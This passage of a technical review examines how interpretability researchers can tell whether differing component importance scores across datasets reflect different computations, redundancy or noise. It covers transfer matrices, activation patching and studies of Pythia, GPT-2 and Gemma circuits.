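To apply the cross-dataset test here, a researcher could record how often each token type goes to each expert, first in conversations and then in code. At layer 0, these frequencies should agree well both within and across the two datasets. In later layers, agreement should stay high within each dataset but fall across them. High agreement at layer 0 would be good evidence of a token effect, but only because the crossed comparison has already shown that changing the token affects routing when the context stays nearly the same.

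Averaging over contexts may also explain an earlier disagreement. The developers of OpenMoE, an older mixture-of-experts model, concluded that routing doesn't depend on context. Hayashi and colleagues object that the developers pooled each token's choices over a whole dataset without checking whether the same token used the same experts in different contexts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* instead suggests that OpenMoE had too little training, and both explanations could be right.

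Expert choices can contain a lot of information about both the token and its context. Hayashi and colleagues cite *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), which recovered 91.2% of input tokens from the expert choices alone. This shows that different tokens lead to different expert choices, but the same token could still lead to several different sets of choices. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) held the model's next output token fixed, and which of ten problems the model was solving could still be identified from the expert choices. This doesn't settle whether the input token determines the experts, because only the output token was fixed.

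Inside the experts, context seems to matter more. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison of neurons using only token types that occurred in all their text samples. If vocabulary caused the gap between kinds of text, the gap should have nearly disappeared. The overlap between different kinds of text rose, from 24% to 48% in the model OLMoE, but so did the overlap within each kind. Across the six models, 74% to 91% of the gap remained.

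Zhou and colleagues conclude that the same tokens use different neurons in different contexts. This is probably right, but only 6 to 11 token types occurred in every sample, and tokens common to English, Chinese and code are unlikely to be typical words. They also pooled those types, so some of the remaining gap could arise because one type is more frequent in code and another in conversation. Comparing the neurons for one token type at a time would rule out this explanation.

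## Testing whether different scores mean a different computation

A component's scores may differ between two datasets even when the researcher has used enough text to rule out noise and the model computes its answers the same way on both. Ablation only measures what happens when a component is missing, and the model may have other ways of doing that component's job.

### How one computation can produce different scores

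Suppose heads P and Q both copy the right answer, and either is enough. On dataset A, removing P alone raises the loss by 0.010 and removing Q alone raises it by 0.012. On dataset B, these figures are swapped. Removing both heads raises the loss by 1 on either dataset. A procedure removes the head whose removal raises the loss less, measures again, and stops when the next removal would raise the loss sharply. It keeps Q on dataset A and P on dataset B. The two circuits share no heads, but each would work on the other dataset, and the intact model uses both heads on both datasets.

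Backup components can change a score even when no selection is involved. As *The Hydra Effect* describes, other heads sometimes contribute more when a researcher ablates an important one. We can write the score as

$$S_c(D) = d_c(D) - b_c(D)$$

where $d_c$ is the damage if every other component carried on as before and $b_c$ is the part of it that backups repair. If $d_c$ is 0.5 on both datasets, and backups repair 0.4 on A but only 0.1 on B, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4. The head's importance seems to quadruple, although it does the same work in the intact model.

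### The transfer matrix

A transfer test gets round this by checking whether the components found on one dataset can do the work on another. The researcher finds a circuit for each condition, such as a dataset or a kind of prompt. For every pair of conditions, the researcher then ablates everything outside one condition's circuit and measures performance on the other condition's data. The results form a matrix, with discovery conditions as rows and evaluation conditions as columns. Here is an invented one:

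| Circuit found on | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Rare words | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The circuit for common words loses 0.20 when it moves to rare words, which might look like specialisation. But the circuit for rare words loses just as much in the same direction, so rare words are simply harder. It is also 0.05 better in both columns, perhaps because it is larger. Write $T_{ij}$ for the accuracy of the circuit found on $i$ and tested on $j$. The average advantage of a circuit on its own condition, with these two effects removed, is

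$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(T_{AA} - T_{BA}) + (T_{BB} - T_{AB})\big]$$

In the example, the advantage is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(0.90 - 0.95) + (0.75 - 0.70)] = 0$, so neither circuit is specialised. If the two off-diagonal accuracies were 0.20 and 0.30 instead, it would be 0.575.

The next step is to use activation patching across conditions. The researcher runs the model on a prompt from condition B, replaces an internal activation with one from a prompt in condition A, and checks whether the output changes to the answer from A. If the model represents the relevant information in the same way in both conditions, this should work about as well as patching between two prompts from A.

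The possible results support different readings:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Circuits differ as much between samples of one dataset as between datasets | Noise, or arbitrary choices during selection |
| Circuits differ more between datasets, but each works on the other | One computation with redundant parts |
| Circuits differ between datasets, and each fails on the other | Different computations |
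| Circuits overlap heavily, but each fails on the other dataset | Shared general-purpose parts, with a small but essential difference |

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contains a sequence of five tokens, then a target token, ten distracting tokens and the same five tokens again. The model should predict the target, which it can do by finding the earlier sequence and copying the token that followed it.

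The study used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested each under five conditions. Four conditions covered different ranges of token frequency, and the fifth was a control that sampled tokens according to their natural frequency. Three independent samples per condition for each model gave 75 circuits. To find each circuit, the researchers tested connections one at a time with resample ablation and removed those whose ablation changed the model's output by less than a threshold. The threshold was the same for all of a model's conditions.

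| Model | Jaccard index, same range | Jaccard index, different ranges | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every model, changing the frequency range had a statistically clear effect on which connections the procedure kept, but the effect was tiny compared with the differences between samples from the same range. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three samples from a range. Despite this, circuits in all five models were about as accurate on test data from another sample as on test data from their own.

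The connections common to all five conditions were not enough to do the task in the larger models. They recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this if the procedure selects among redundant connections, because a strict intersection drops any connection that the procedure left out even once. A separate gradient-based score supports this explanation. It ranked most of the connections found in only one condition outside the cutoff for a circuit of that size, and those found in all five well inside it.

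Accuracy fell more between distant frequency ranges than the averages show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer ranges scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common ranges scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens kept more connections. Averaging the two directions should remove most of the effect of size, and it gives 82%, about six points below the 88% that the model's circuits scored on their own conditions. The comparison is rough, because the 88% includes the control and accuracies near 100% have little room to rise, but it suggests that transfer was less complete than a two-point gap implies.

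Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the connections that looked specific to one range by adding them to the common core. The average gain in accuracy on the other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on that range. The researchers describe the added connections as unique to one condition, but the gain in each model matches the whole gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The additions therefore seem to include everything outside the core, even connections that up to four conditions share. If so, these percentages restate the accuracies in the table and are not separate evidence.

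### Whether a small specialisation remains

The circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition, which was statistically clear in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation because it disappeared with zero ablation. But with zero ablation, adding the connections raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, so there was almost nothing to measure. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but the results varied too much for it to be statistically clear. The circuits may therefore still be weakly specialised.

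The test can also miss effects. The smallest advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The method keeps a connection either at every position in the prompt or at none, so it can't detect a difference in where the model uses the connection.

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the same test can detect a difference that is known to exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLPs did the reverse.

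Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the test can detect a switch between attention and MLPs in a four-layer model. Two mechanisms in a trained language model could differ much less, for example by using different attention heads in the same layer, and this control doesn't show that the test would distinguish them.

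The activation exchanges are weaker evidence than they appear. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one frequency range and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another range. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and exchanges within a range worked no better. But these figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was late in the model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the residual stream probably already contains the answer, so inserting it would change the output regardless of how the model found that answer. Exchanging the outputs of the heads that locate the earlier sequence would be a stronger test.

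Token frequency did affect when the models settled on their final prediction. This happened 78% to 90% of the way through their layers for rare tokens, but 61% to 72% of the way through for common ones. The models may use the same components in both cases but take longer on rare tokens.

A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. Circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own frequency range, and the difference was statistically clear in only one of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the activation exchanges on this task.

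### When the evaluation makes a circuit work

The method used to test a circuit can make transfer look better than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions in two ways. Accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only those connections, and 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, which is a common but coarser method. In Pythia-1.4B the difference was 85 percentage points. A transfer matrix built with the coarser method could show excellent transfer in every cell only because each circuit restores most of the model.

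In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious version of this problem in a well-known circuit. GPT-2 Small uses this circuit to pick the right name to finish a sentence, such as "Mary" for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit's discoverers described a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. Adding "Mary was happy" after "store", for instance, makes both names occur twice.

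The circuit worked anyway. The table shows how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did much worse than the circuit on the new prompts, so the circuit no longer describes what the model does. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's results would miss this and conclude that it transfers very well.

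Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablations. On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. It omits the equivalent path from "Mary", and the evaluation mean-ablates everything the circuit omits. On the new prompts, "Mary" is repeated too, but the ablation removes that information. The circuit therefore suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary", while the full model detects both repetitions and gives a less confident output.

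Nainani and colleagues also found new circuits for the two kinds of prompt. Both contained every head in the original circuit, and their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. They conclude that circuits may be more general than researchers had thought. This is reasonable as a claim about components, but it doesn't support the three-step algorithm, which can't explain how the full model still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. Each column of a transfer matrix should therefore include the full model's performance, and a circuit that far outperforms the model should count as a failure.

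### Agreement without the claimed mechanism

The opposite mistake is to assume that a component does a particular job because it behaves consistently across datasets. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. A model could check either that the string had as many opening as closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. Strings such as "))((" reveal which rule a model learned, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

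Some models had attention heads that separated positions where nesting had failed from the rest, and Li and colleagues distinguish two types. Violation-detecting heads attend to the positions where nesting has failed. Sign-matching heads attend to positions with the same status as the end of the string, so on the new strings they usually attend to positions where nesting is intact. Models that had either type of head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings.

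Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the new strings, measured by the nesting rule, fell in models with violation-detecting heads and rose in models with sign-matching heads. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a model would probably follow the rule, even though those heads made it worse at doing so. Comparing attention patterns alone would not have shown this, which is another reason to use signed ablation scores on the new data.

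The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Each data point is a whole model rather than a head, and the effects on familiar strings were so small that there was little variation to correlate.

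*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives more evidence for the role of the heads it examined. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.88, but by at most 0.49 on other kinds of problem. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring one head's original activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results are consistent with the idea that this head signals which operation the model should perform.

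To test this, Quirke took the head's activation from a time-addition problem and inserted it into a time-subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but inserting an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34. The transferred activation therefore affected the output broadly and did not specifically carry addition.

Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of problem, and no head cleanly transferred its computation. This is good evidence that the usual tests don't establish that a computation is portable, but weaker evidence that the models have no portable computation. The target prompt still asked for subtraction, so other heads could have kept supplying that information. In a separate check, adding a known task representation to an ambiguous prompt raised the success rate from 27%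 to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The clock-time head is also in the model's first layer, where it can only combine information about individual tokens. It may supply something that later layers need for the operation without representing the operation itself.

### Features and heads across tasks

Transfer can also fail because the selection procedure chose the wrong part. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 131,000. The researchers selected the features that best predicted answerability on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and tested them on four other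 datasets.

The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Several also worked well on equations with missing variables, and a few on another dataset of passages and questions, but they did badly on yes/no questions. When Heindrich and colleagues searched the other datasets directly, they found good features at an earlier layer for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but these were not the features selected on SQuAD. Combining more of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

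They conclude that the standard search can fail even when good features are available. This is right for each dataset separately, but it leaves open whether the model has a single feature for answerability. A feature that works on equations might only respond to an undefined variable. Searching on several datasets at once and testing on another would help settle this. The study measures how well features predict answerability, so showing whether the model uses them would require ablation.

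Ablation results are more consistent for attention heads that retrieve facts from long documents. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used eight fact-extraction tasks based on company filings. For each task, they ablated its top retrieval heads and measured accuracy on all eight. In each of three models, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks, which suggests that the tasks share a common pool of heads. Restoring these heads' activations recovered much of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

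The broad damage counts against the idea that each task has its own separate set of heads. It doesn't show that the heads do the same thing in every task, since any task with a long document may need them. The tasks whose heads did the most damage hardly matched across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15, while the tasks that suffered most matched somewhat better, at 0.18 to 0.59. Anand and colleagues conclude that models use different heads but are vulnerable on the same tasks. With only eight tasks, the match is hard to measure precisely. If each task is one data point, an $R^2$ of 0.59 means a correlation of 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.96.

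### Instability as a fact about the model

Some researchers consider changes in importance scores informative even if the underlying computation is hard to identify. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes that a model generalises well when it applies the same circuit throughout a task. Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, then scored about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B for each subtask and compared the subtasks' scores using Spearman correlations.

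At a correlation of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers doesn't change a sum, so a model with one general method should do equally well on both. But accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20%. Sun found something similar in phi-1.5, a small language model, with logical expressions built from "true", "false" and "not". Adding parentheses to these expressions never changes the answer, but it changed the importance scores and reduced performance by 40%.

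These results link unstable scores to inconsistent performance, but poor performance could itself change the scores. The scores measure damage to performance, and a model that already gets most answers wrong has little to lose, so its scores could change even if it attempts the same computation. The interpretation also depends on the task. When Sun added "and" to the expressions, parentheses again changed the scores, but performance was stable. Sun considers this appropriate because parentheses can now change the order of evaluation. A low correlation is therefore a bad sign only where we already know that the model should use the same method.

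Sun also found that asking models to reason step by step made their scores more stable on questions about sports. This test compared random fifths of one dataset, so it measures how reliable the scores are, and Sun acknowledges that it partly measures variance. Step-by-step reasoning may make scores less noisy without making the model use one method more consistently.

Sun accepts that the same algorithm can produce different importance scores, and doesn't regard this as a flaw in the measure. A model with several mechanisms for one job takes longer to describe, and in learning theory longer descriptions give weaker guarantees of generalisation. The copying experiment is a counterexample to any simple version of this argument, because the four larger Pythia models had at least 92.9% accuracy on every frequency range even though their circuits overlapped by as little as 0.37.

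Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, use instability to estimate how well a vision transformer performs on unfamiliar images. Their Circuit Shift Score compares the model's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones. They report that the score correlates with performance better than existing measures do, by 34.1% on average. Versions of the score include the Spearman, cosine and Jaccard comparisons used for importance scores.

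The new images included photographs with added blur or snow, and tissue slides from different hospitals. In one test, the nine domains were three artistic styles, each split at random into three, so they provide little more evidence than three domains would. A score like this could still warn of failures after a model is in use, even if it doesn't detect a new computation. Blur, for example, could make the model less certain and change the measured effect of many connections while the model still processed images the same way.

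The most informative comparisons are between datasets on which the model is equally accurate and the scores are equally reliable. If the scores differ because the model uses a different method on each dataset, circuits should fail to transfer between datasets whose scores correlate weakly. If they differ because the model has redundant parts, the circuits should transfer, and ablating the redundant parts together should give similar scores on both datasets. The correlation might also predict later errors even though the circuits transfer. It would then be a useful warning sign, like the sign-matching heads, but not evidence of a different mechanism. One way to find out would be to test the circuit from each of Sun's 64 addition subtasks on the other subtasks.
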